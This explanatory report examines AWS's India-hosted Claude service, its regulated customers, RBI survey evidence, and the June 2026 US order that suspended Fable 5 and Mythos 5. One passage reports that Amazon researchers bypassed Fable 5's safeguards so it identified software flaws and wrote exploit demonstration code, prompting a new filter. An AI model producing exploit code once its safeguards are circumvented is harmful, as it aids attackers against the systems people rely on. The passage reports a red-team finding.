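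Japan is the most useful comparison for an Indian buyer. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists a Japanese profile for that model, but AWS lists none for its successor, Opus 5. A bank in Tokyo that built a system on Opus 4.8 with local processing cannot move it to Opus 5 without letting requests leave Japan. A bank in Mumbai could face the same choice when AWS retires Opus 5, because AWS has warned that some profiles may not receive new models, and the India profile is probably one of them.

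## Are regulated organisations using Claude more because of it?

It is too early to say. Several regulated organisations used Claude before the India service opened, and Anthropic's Indian revenue figures also predate it. Reliance and CRED have tested the service, but this does not show that either has moved important work to it. Surveys by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) in 2025 suggest that data location is one of several obstacles to AI in Indian finance, and that many smaller institutions have more basic ones.

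### Does data residency decide whether AI gets past the trial stage?

Sandeep Dutta, who heads AWS in India and South Asia, said at the October launch that for some of India's most regulated industries, data residency is "the parameter that decides" between a pilot and production, Business Standard reported. Irina Ghose of Anthropic had made much the same argument in August. A pilot is a trial in which, for example, ten clerks might use Claude for a month to draft replies to complaints, while in production the whole complaints desk would rely on it every day.

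In September, however, Ghose gave a different explanation at a financial technology conference in Mumbai. She said companies had moved beyond experimenting with AI, partly because far more projects were producing proven results. Several uses in banking, insurance and healthcare had reached "mature stages of evaluation", according to Business Standard's *India key to Anthropic's global strategy and AI playbooks* (2026). She also called keeping data inside the country an industry requirement, but the India service was not yet on general sale then. If those projects enter production this winter, they will seem to confirm Dutta's claim, even if better results were the main reason.

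Ghose made a more modest claim than Dutta at the launch, saying local processing could let customers resume deployments they had paused while waiting for it, Free Press Journal reported. This is plausible for a stockbroker, whose regulator restricts where it can process client data. Nitin Bawankule, who runs OpenAI's enterprise sales in India, was also more careful than Dutta, calling local processing "a key part" of adopting AI with confidence, Mboizi reports.

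All three executives work for companies that sell local processing, so they have a reason to present location as the main obstacle. But their sales staff hear directly from banks why projects stall, which makes the modest claim credible. Dutta's stronger claim needs evidence from the customers themselves.

### What is known about each customer

| Organisation | What it has done with Claude | Does it use the India endpoint? |
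|---|---|---|
| Reliance, CRED | Tested the India service in private preview | Yes, at least for testing |
| Mahindra Group | Plans to expand its use of Claude across the group | Probably, or it plans to |
| NPCI | Used Claude by August; is building its AiNxt platform with it | Not known |
| Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank, Godrej Industries | Used Claude by August | Not known |
| Kotak Bank | Welcomed the August announcement | Not known |
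| TCS, Infosys, Cognizant, LTTS | Use Claude in their own work or build it into products for clients | Not known |

Rediff listed Reliance, CRED, TCS and NPCI as organisations already using or building with the new service, but the statements in Business Standard support that only for Reliance and CRED.

CRED is also the customer with the most specific results, but they didn't come from local processing. In February, about eight months before the India service opened, Anthropic said that CRED was delivering new features twice as fast with Claude Code and that its automated tests covered 10% more of its software.

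Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and Godrej Industries already used Claude "across their operations", according to Shinde. If that work included customers' data, the location of processing had not stopped them. But if it was mostly programming, the banks may have been waiting for local processing before using Claude on more sensitive data.

Razorpay, a payments company, is a possible counterexample to Dutta's claim. In February, Anthropic named it as one of the Indian startups building on Claude and said that AI was part of its risk systems and decision-making. Anthropic wrote "AI" instead of "Claude", so some or all of those systems may run on other models. Even so, Razorpay was already using AI for important financial work well before Claude was available on Indian servers.

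Kotak Bank's chief executive, Ashok Vaswani, told NDTV in August that he was glad to see in-country inference come to India "as we all explore" how to use such technologies responsibly. He did not say that Kotak used Claude or planned to.

The IT companies have the largest deployments. TCS is giving Claude to 50,000 employees, Free Press Journal reported, citing the Economic Times. Infosys is adding Claude to Topaz, its set of AI products, and LTTS is building it into its engineering platforms. Cognizant uses Claude in systems for its clients and is deploying it to 350,000 employees worldwide. Many of these companies' clients are American or European, so a programmer in Chennai may be using Claude to repair software for a bank in Ohio, which counts as Indian use even though no Indian bank is involved.

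These companies could still matter a great deal for the India service, because a bank without AI specialists will probably hire one of them. Amit Kapur, who leads TCS's AI business, said at the launch that TCS saw growing demand from regulated industries, but he didn't name any bank or insurer that had bought a system using the India endpoint.

### NPCI's AiNxt

NPCI's AiNxt is the most concrete project in the launch coverage. It is a platform where organisations can build and run AI agents, with tools for both programmers and non-programmers. A bank might use it to build an agent that collects the records of a disputed payment. An NPCI executive, Sampath Kumar Rangasamy, said in October that NPCI was building AiNxt "with Claude".

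That could mean NPCI's programmers use Claude to write the platform's software, or that agents on the platform use Claude. The second would matter much more for data residency, because the agents might handle payment records. But Business Standard's *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (2026) described AiNxt as a "bring-your-own-model" platform, which lets users choose their AI models. Each bank could choose Claude through the India profile or a different company's model.

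NPCI launched AiNxt on 9 September, nearly four weeks before the India endpoint opened to everyone. It therefore did not need the endpoint to be generally available to launch the platform, although NPCI may have been counting on that availability for later use. On 4 November NPCI formed a unit for AI and blockchain, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Payments Authority NPCI Forms Unit To Push into AI, Blockchain Tech* (2026). This suggests that NPCI will do more with AI, but it does not show which models NPCI will use or where they will run.

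In September, NPCI put a separate project on hold, a protocol for using AI with UPI, India's instant payment system. It was working on how to protect users, who is liable when an AI agent "goes rogue", and what governance standards to apply, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). Local processing cannot resolve these issues, because an agent that pays the wrong shop causes the same loss wherever its model runs.

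### Anthropic's figures on India

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubled | October 2025 to 16 February 2026 | Run-rate revenue in India, with no amount given |
| Second-largest market | January 2026, and repeated since | Claude.ai, the version of Claude for individuals and teams |
| Nearly half of use | January 2026 | Share of Claude.ai use in India for computing and mathematical tasks |
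| 45.2% | Reported October 2026 | Software development's share of Indian users' work-related tasks |
| 5.8% | 2025 | India's share of Anthropic's "customer base" |

Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. If Indian customers paid Anthropic $1 million in a month, for example, the annual run rate would be $12 million. Anthropic did not state the amount or the period it used, so the doubling could have started from a small base.

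Most of the usage figures cover Claude.ai, whose requests do not go through the India endpoint, so they would not show whether banks had started using the India profile. When it appointed Ghose, Anthropic attributed the "nearly half" figure to its fourth Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, and specified that the figure covered Claude.ai.

The last figure comes from *Explained* (Lakshmi T, 2026), a Daily Pioneer article that gives no source for it. "Customer base" could mean people with an account, companies that pay, or something else, so the 5.8% is a poor baseline for measuring growth.

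The India service cannot have caused the doubling in revenue, which was complete by February. Anthropic reported the doubling more than five months before it announced the service and more than seven months before the service opened. Companies sometimes start projects early because they expect a new product, and this may have added a little to growth later, in August and September.

Growth since October will also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic has made several other changes in India. In July it introduced rupee prices for its Pro and Max subscriptions (Rediff's *Claude AI Now More Accessible With Rupee Pricing In India* (2026)). In August it hired a head of applied AI to help Indian companies move beyond experiments, according to Lakshmi T. It has also released better models. Any of these could raise Indian revenue even if no requests went through the India endpoint.

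### What holds back AI in Indian finance?

The best evidence on obstacles comes from two surveys in an August 2025 report on responsible AI by a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee. The larger survey covered 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other institutions that the RBI supervises, which together hold close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them (20.8%) were using or developing AI, and much of it was simple, such as programs that follow fixed rules.

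Small institutions lower the average rate of AI use. Indian Cooperative's *RBI Panel flags AI gap in Co-op Banks, moots shared ‘Landing Zones’* reports that 16 of the 264 urban co-operative banks in the survey used AI, and none in the smallest category did. The RBI committee attributed the gap between large and small institutions mainly to limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure. A co-operative bank with no AI staff and no project that would pay for itself has little reason to use the India profile.

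The second survey covered 76 banks, lenders, financial technology firms and technology companies in more depth, and RBI staff then interviewed technology or data chiefs at 55 of them. Two-thirds were exploring at least one use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. Most of this work was still experimental, such as chatbots for employees. The organisations were reluctant to use generative AI in financial services for customers because the data was sensitive and the models' answers could not be explained and might be biased.

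The first of those concerns is the report's strongest support for what AWS and Anthropic say. But a bank can worry about sensitive data for reasons other than which country it is in. For example, local processing does not stop a clerk from seeing the wrong customer's account in Claude's answer.

The committee listed five barriers to wider use of AI: too few skilled people, high costs, a lack of good data for training models, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. Experts told Computer Weekly, in comments on the report, that gaps in talent and data infrastructure might slow adoption. Local processing doesn't ease the skills shortage or improve a bank's records, and it probably adds 10% to the price of Claude. It helps more with computing power, because a bank can rent Claude on Indian servers for work it would not send abroad. It also removes some legal uncertainty, but it doesn't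 settle questions such as how a bank should explain an AI-assisted decision to a customer.

When RBI staff asked organisations what they wanted guidance on, the answers included cross-border data flows, privacy, bias, transparency and the use of outside language models. Where data goes is therefore a concern for Indian finance. But 85% of respondents to the second survey wanted a regulatory framework for AI, which suggests that many were unsure about much more than data location.

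Many institutions also lacked the controls they would need to run AI in production. Only a third of respondents had any board-level framework for overseeing AI. Of the 127 institutions that used or were developing AI, 18% kept audit logs. Bedrock can supply some of the missing logs, with or without the India profile, but a bank's board has to set up the oversight framework itself.

The surveys are partly out of date for late 2026, because the RBI collected responses between January and May 2025 and AI models have become far more capable since then. If unreliable model output and weak business cases now stop fewer projects, data location could account for a larger share of the remaining obstacles. It may also matter more to the big banks that are Claude's most likely customers than to the average institution surveyed.

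### What would show an effect?

The most convincing evidence would come from a bank naming a system that it had tested successfully, refused to put into production because requests were processed abroad, and then approved after 5 October. A few such cases would show that the service had made a difference, but not how large a difference.

To measure the effect, AWS would have to separate new work from work that customers had moved. Suppose the bank in Mumbai already used Claude through the global profile to draft replies to 500,000 letters a month, after removing names and account numbers. If it switched to the India profile, AWS would record another 2.4 billion tokens a month on that profile, but the bank's total use of Claude would rise only if it also gave Claude letters it had previously held back. AWS should therefore count each regulated customer's tokens across all profiles, along with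 the number of its systems in production.

Comparing banks and insurers with Indian software companies would help to rule out other causes. The software companies also get the new models, but most of them have looser data rules. If total use grew by 60% among banks and insurers in the six months after the launch, and by 45% among software companies, the India service might account for up to 15 percentage points of the banks' and insurers' growth. Retailers would be a worse comparison, because Diwali falls within those months and sharply increases their traffic.

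A second test is to compare Claude with OpenAI's models, which AWS began processing in India on 18 August for customers with "regulatory requirements of in-country inferencing". A bank whose only obstacle was where requests were processed could have started using GPT-5.6 Terra in production then, without waiting for Claude. If regulated customers' use of OpenAI's models jumped in August and their use of Claude jumped in October, local processing would be a likely cause of both. AWS could run the same check for Australia, where it has processed Claude requests locally for more than a year.

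## Does processing in India reduce dependence on the United States?

Processing Claude requests in India does little to reduce dependence on the United States. The computers are in Mumbai and Hyderabad, but AWS runs them, Anthropic supplies the models, and the US government can give orders to both companies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide for almost three weeks, so servers in India would not have kept them running. Anthropic's other models kept working, though, and a bank that uses Claude for complaint letters has fairly cheap ways to prepare for another withdrawal.

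### Location, operator and government

Indian writers and executives use "sovereign AI" to mean several kinds of control. The India profile gives the bank in Mumbai control over location, because it fixes the country where Claude reads a customer's letter. The bank still has no control over operation, since AWS can switch off the servers and Anthropic can retire a model or ask AWS to remove it.

Legal control belongs to whichever government can give those companies orders. India can regulate what AWS and Anthropic do in the country, fine them, or shut them out. But it has no practical way to make an American company supply a model if American law forbids it. Business Standard made a similar point the day after the October launch, calling local inference "one layer of sovereignty, not the whole stack".

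### How the US government withdrew two Claude models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

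The US government learned of Amazon's findings. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June in Washington (2:51 am on Saturday in India), Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in NewsTimes, quotes the letter's main terms, under which Anthropic would need a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

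The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. AWS revoked access on Bedrock "for all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to the AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available.

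Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion to the problem. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the matter.

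Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the ban on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described as an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Bedrock again.

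Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained while working with the US government. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Programmers in India therefore now use safeguards that Anthropic adjusted to satisfy the US government. Anthropic also promised to give US officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test them before a broad release.

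At first, only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. In August, Lakshmi T reported that a handful of Indian government agencies and companies had access to Mythos Preview, a different restricted model for security testing.

### Would servers in Mumbai have kept Fable 5 running?

If AWS had already offered an India profile for Fable 5 that June, and the bank in Mumbai had been using it for complaint letters, the bank would still have lost the model on Saturday morning.

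Lutnick's order covered "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The bank is an Indian company and its clerk is an Indian citizen, so under those words alone Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve them from any server, whether in Virginia or Mumbai. In US export rules, a "transfer (in-country)" is a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country, so the order could also cover a copy of the model that was already in India. Anthropic might have needed a licence to serve even an American employee at the bank's Mumbai office, because the order also covered exports to any destination.

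AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in two Regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. When Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, all customers lost the model, including those using the Stockholm Region.

The order may have been unlawful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and had said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied the order to the whole world.

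Local servers might weaken an Indian customer's legal position. When the bank sends a letter to a server in Virginia, it receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that exchange a release of technology, but says access to the weights probably is. To process requests in Mumbai, AWS has to put the weights on servers there. US officials could therefore find it easier to justify controls on a model installed in India than on an Indian customer's use of a model in America. They would still face other objections, including that the administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item.

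Even a good legal argument would not have restored service quickly. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. Rep. Liccardo's office asked on 18 June whether the Commerce Department had followed the required procedure (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

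### What American investigators can demand

The US government can also use its power over American companies to obtain data, mainly through the CLOUD Act of March 2018. The act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid order, even if the data is in another country. If the bank in Mumbai stores its request log with AWS, an American prosecutor investigating card fraud could in principle get a warrant for it.

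Under the Act, investigators still need a legal order to get data from AWS's servers. For the content of messages, that normally means a warrant from a judge. A provider can ask a court to set aside an order that conflicts with foreign law. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* notes that courts can consider comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws.

The Act lets the United States make agreements with other governments on such requests. Without an agreement, each country can use its existing legal process but may run into a conflict of laws, according to the US Department of Justice. If the Indian government barred the bank's records from leaving the country under the data protection Act, AWS could receive an American order to produce a record that Indian law forbade it to send.

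These demands appear to be rare for business customers. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* states that AWS has not disclosed any business or government customers' content stored abroad to the US government under the Act since it began reporting the number in 2020. Microsoft says that 0.008% of the demands it has received since the Act passed led it to disclose foreign business content to American law enforcement. Both companies have an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and AWS's figure covers only one law, while American intelligence agencies have other powers. Even so, a badly protected backup is a greater risk to a bank than a demand from an American prosecutor.

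On its security blog, AWS also promises to challenge demands it considers too broad or in conflict with local law, and to notify customers before disclosing their content. A customer that gets this notice can hire its own lawyers.

Encryption protects stored copies better, but only if the bank holds the keys. AWS argues in the Law Society of Ireland's *Get off my cloud* that encrypted content is useless without the keys. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, points out that a provider that can decrypt the data counts as controlling it, so a court can compel the provider to use the key. Many customers create and manage their own keys with AWS's key service, but that service is part of AWS's infrastructure. The safest choice for an old complaint file is to encrypt it before uploading it and keep the key on the bank's own equipment.

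That method can't protect a letter while Claude is reading it. But because Bedrock does not keep Opus 5 requests by default, AWS would have no old prompts of its own to hand over. The obvious target would be the bank's log, so who holds the log and its key matters more here than location.

### India's reaction

The June suspension caused alarm in India partly because Indian companies had just begun to rely more heavily on Claude. Anthropic had announced its partnership with TCS shortly before. Singh (2026) reports in *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future* that Aakrit Vaish, who runs the AI investment platform Activate, was "shocked and confused" and planned to encourage the companies he backs to depend less on a few American suppliers.

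Vijay Rayapati's software company, Atomicwork, has about 25 employees in the United States, but much of its engineering team is in Bengaluru. He worried that, under the order as written, an American rival with only American staff could have used Fable 5 while his engineers could not. Anthropic prevented this by cutting off everyone, but a company that could check nationality might have kept serving its American users.

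The Indian government raised the matter with the US government. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, told reporters in late June that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*. Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, promised a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Krishnan said the Americans had also assured India that they would not cut off access to technology once they had provided it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). The assurance was spoken, and Krishnan also said that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", which leaves the United States to decide who is trusted. He sensibly concluded that India needs at least three or four reliable suppliers of important technologies.

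The Indian government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy. Free Press Journal's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, which draws on the Economic Times, reports that officials wanted more data centres in India to keep processing in the country. More data centres would help with that, but they would help with future American restrictions only if the companies running them, and the models on them, were outside American control.

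### The critics' best case

After the suspension, Pratyush Kumar, head of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned countries not to confuse access with ownership (Business Today, *Don't confuse access with ownership*, 2026). Kumar sells an alternative, but his distinction describes the India endpoint well. Anthropic rents capacity from AWS to serve Indian customers, and those customers rent access from AWS. If the permission to use Claude ends, the bank has no copy of the model to run.

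That can happen quickly. In June, Anthropic received the order without notice or a detailed explanation and disabled the models the same evening. Indian customers also cannot predict which models are at risk. Haiku 4.5, now available through the India endpoint, could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed the government about Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, this makes the order look excessive, but it also means that a small, old or ordinary model would not necessarily be safe from a similar order.

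Anthropic's relations with the US government add to the risk. Lakshmi T reports that in February 2026 President Trump barred the federal government from using Claude. The Pentagon, which had disagreed with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons, designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic contested the designation in court. The dispute did not cut off Indian customers, but it makes Anthropic a less certain supplier.

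Local processing could also increase dependence. Before October, a cautious bank might have used Claude for programming but not for customers' letters. Now that requests can be processed in India, the bank can build its complaints desk around Claude, train staff to rely on it and let the old procedures lapse. A shutdown would then do far more harm than it would have the year before. If the bank handles 500,000 letters a month, an 18-day suspension would affect about 300,000 of them.

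### What local processing still achieves

The India profile serves customers who must process data in India. Anthropic and AWS did not promise in October to protect customers from the US government. A stockbroker whose regulator requires approved data centres can't use Claude on client data without Indian servers, so the broker needs them even if the US government could one day cut off access to the model. Refusing the service because of that risk would leave the broker without Claude for this work now.

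The June order also had limited practical effect. Most of Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same day, although Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check their own policies and promises to customers first. The older model would have summarised a two-page letter nearly as well. The three models in the India launch do not include Fable, so a bank that uses only those is less exposed to an order aimed at Anthropic's most powerful models, but no less exposed to one aimed at the whole company.

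Customers can also change supplier, as some did during the shutdown. Lakshmi T reports that the AI startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Switching to OpenAI's local service would be easy on Bedrock, but it would protect the bank only against problems at Anthropic. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, another American developer said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Axios reported separately that OpenAI's model had been through government reviews. To protect itself against US government restrictions, the bank needs a model it can keep using without an American company continuing to supply it.

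For most complaints desks, insurers and brokers, the defenders have the better argument, provided that the customer prepares a fallback. These customers face a near-certain problem with location and an uncertain risk of withdrawal. The critics have a stronger case about systems that the whole country relies on. If agents that investigate failed UPI payments stopped working at every bank at once, the old staff and procedures could not handle the work. NPCI's AiNxt platform lets banks bring their own models, which should make such a failure less likely if they choose different ones.

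### Alternatives and who could switch them off

| Option | Who could still stop it | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through the India profile | Anthropic, AWS or the US government | The newest models, and probably 10% more than global routing |
| Claude in the customer's own data centre | Anthropic, AWS or the US government | Flexibility, because the machines are dedicated to one customer or group |
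| Open-weight model on Bedrock in Mumbai | AWS or the US government | Some ability |
| Open-weight model on Indian-run machines | The Indian operator or government; the US could restrict new chips | Some ability, and the convenience of paying only for tokens used |
| Model trained in India | Its developer or the Indian government; the US could restrict new chips | Probably more ability, plus the cost of development |

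**Open-weight models run by Indian firms.** Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot take back a copy the bank already has. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged the government in June to get organisations to adopt smaller open models, "both Indian and Chinese", Singh reports. A Chinese model running on a disconnected server in Mumbai sends nothing to China. The bank would still have to test it for bias and security flaws, and its board might object to the model's origin.

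Who runs a model matters as much as its licence. AWS offers the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 in Mumbai for about a third of the input price of Sonnet 5 on the India profile, but a bank that uses it there still depends on an American company. To stop relying on AWS, the bank would have to run the model on its own machines or an Indian provider's. Even Indian platforms can contain American parts. Business Standard reported that Yotta, an Indian data centre company, launched its "sovereign" platform for AI agents in partnership with IBM.

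Running a model independently can cost more than renting Claude, because the machines cost money even when they are idle. If the bank rented an eight-chip server at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, it would pay about $11,700 a month, compared with $8,800 to process all its letters with Sonnet 5 in India. It would also need engineers and probably a second server in case the first failed. A company with several times as much work might save money, since it could keep the machines busy. Open-weight models are generally weaker than the best American ones, but Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's tests suggests that the difference is small for some tasks.

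**Models trained in India.** An Indian developer could write its own safeguards, choose its own training data and give priority to Indian languages. It would also answer to the Indian government, which would appeal to some customers more than others. Sarvam and C-DAC, a government computing centre, are working on a system that covers computers, models and applications. But Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) warns that India also depends on foreign computing power, software frameworks and AI platforms. An order like Lutnick's could not remove an Indian model from chips already in the country, but restrictions on new chips could prevent its developer from training a successor.

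Catching up would be expensive. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a total allocation of Rs 10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion) and had brought in more than 38,000 AI chips by June. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) every year, nearly five times the Mission's entire allocation. The annual amount would slightly exceed Amazon's planned average annual spending on cloud infrastructure in India, which does not have to cover developing a leading model.

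Some Indian business leaders, including Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, favour building applications instead, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that India lacks the computing power and chip industry to match the leading models, and should use the size of its market as leverage. India has that leverage with Anthropic, which wants Indian customers, but it was less useful in June because the decision was the Commerce Department's. India's position as Anthropic's second-largest market did not prevent the order. A smaller Indian model that handles bank letters well in Hindi and Marathi would be a more achievable backup than a rival to Fable.

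Since 2 December 2026, customers have been able to run Claude in their own data centres. This is closer to having AWS install a small private Region in the customer's building than to owning the system. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026). A group, such as several government agencies, can share one installation.

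The arrangement gives a bank more control over its data. Letters stay inside the bank's security perimeter during processing, and Amazon says the hardware prevents Amazon's operators from accessing what customers are running. That should leave AWS with less to hand over if it receives an American warrant. The bank can also disconnect the building from outside networks, but AWS could then no longer maintain the equipment.

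Running Claude in its own data centre would give the bank no extra protection against an order like the one in June. The bank would still be a foreign person, and its data centre in Navi Mumbai would still be a foreign destination. Anthropic could stop supplying the model, and AWS could stop running it. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as available, with Fable in a limited number of regions, so an Indian customer might get newer models than the India profile offers. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank, Forlex and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations, but no Indian one. The Mumbai bank's Claude bill is $8,800 a month, so it would have far too little work to justify dedicated machines.

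A cheaper precaution for that bank is to keep Claude on the India profile and regularly send perhaps 1% of its letters to an open-weight model on an Indian provider's servers. At 5,000 letters a month, clerks would soon find out which kinds of complaint the second model handles badly. The bank would also need an agreement with the provider on how quickly it could supply enough machines for the other 495,000 letters if the bank lost access to Claude, because many of Claude's other Indian customers would be looking for the same machines at the same time.
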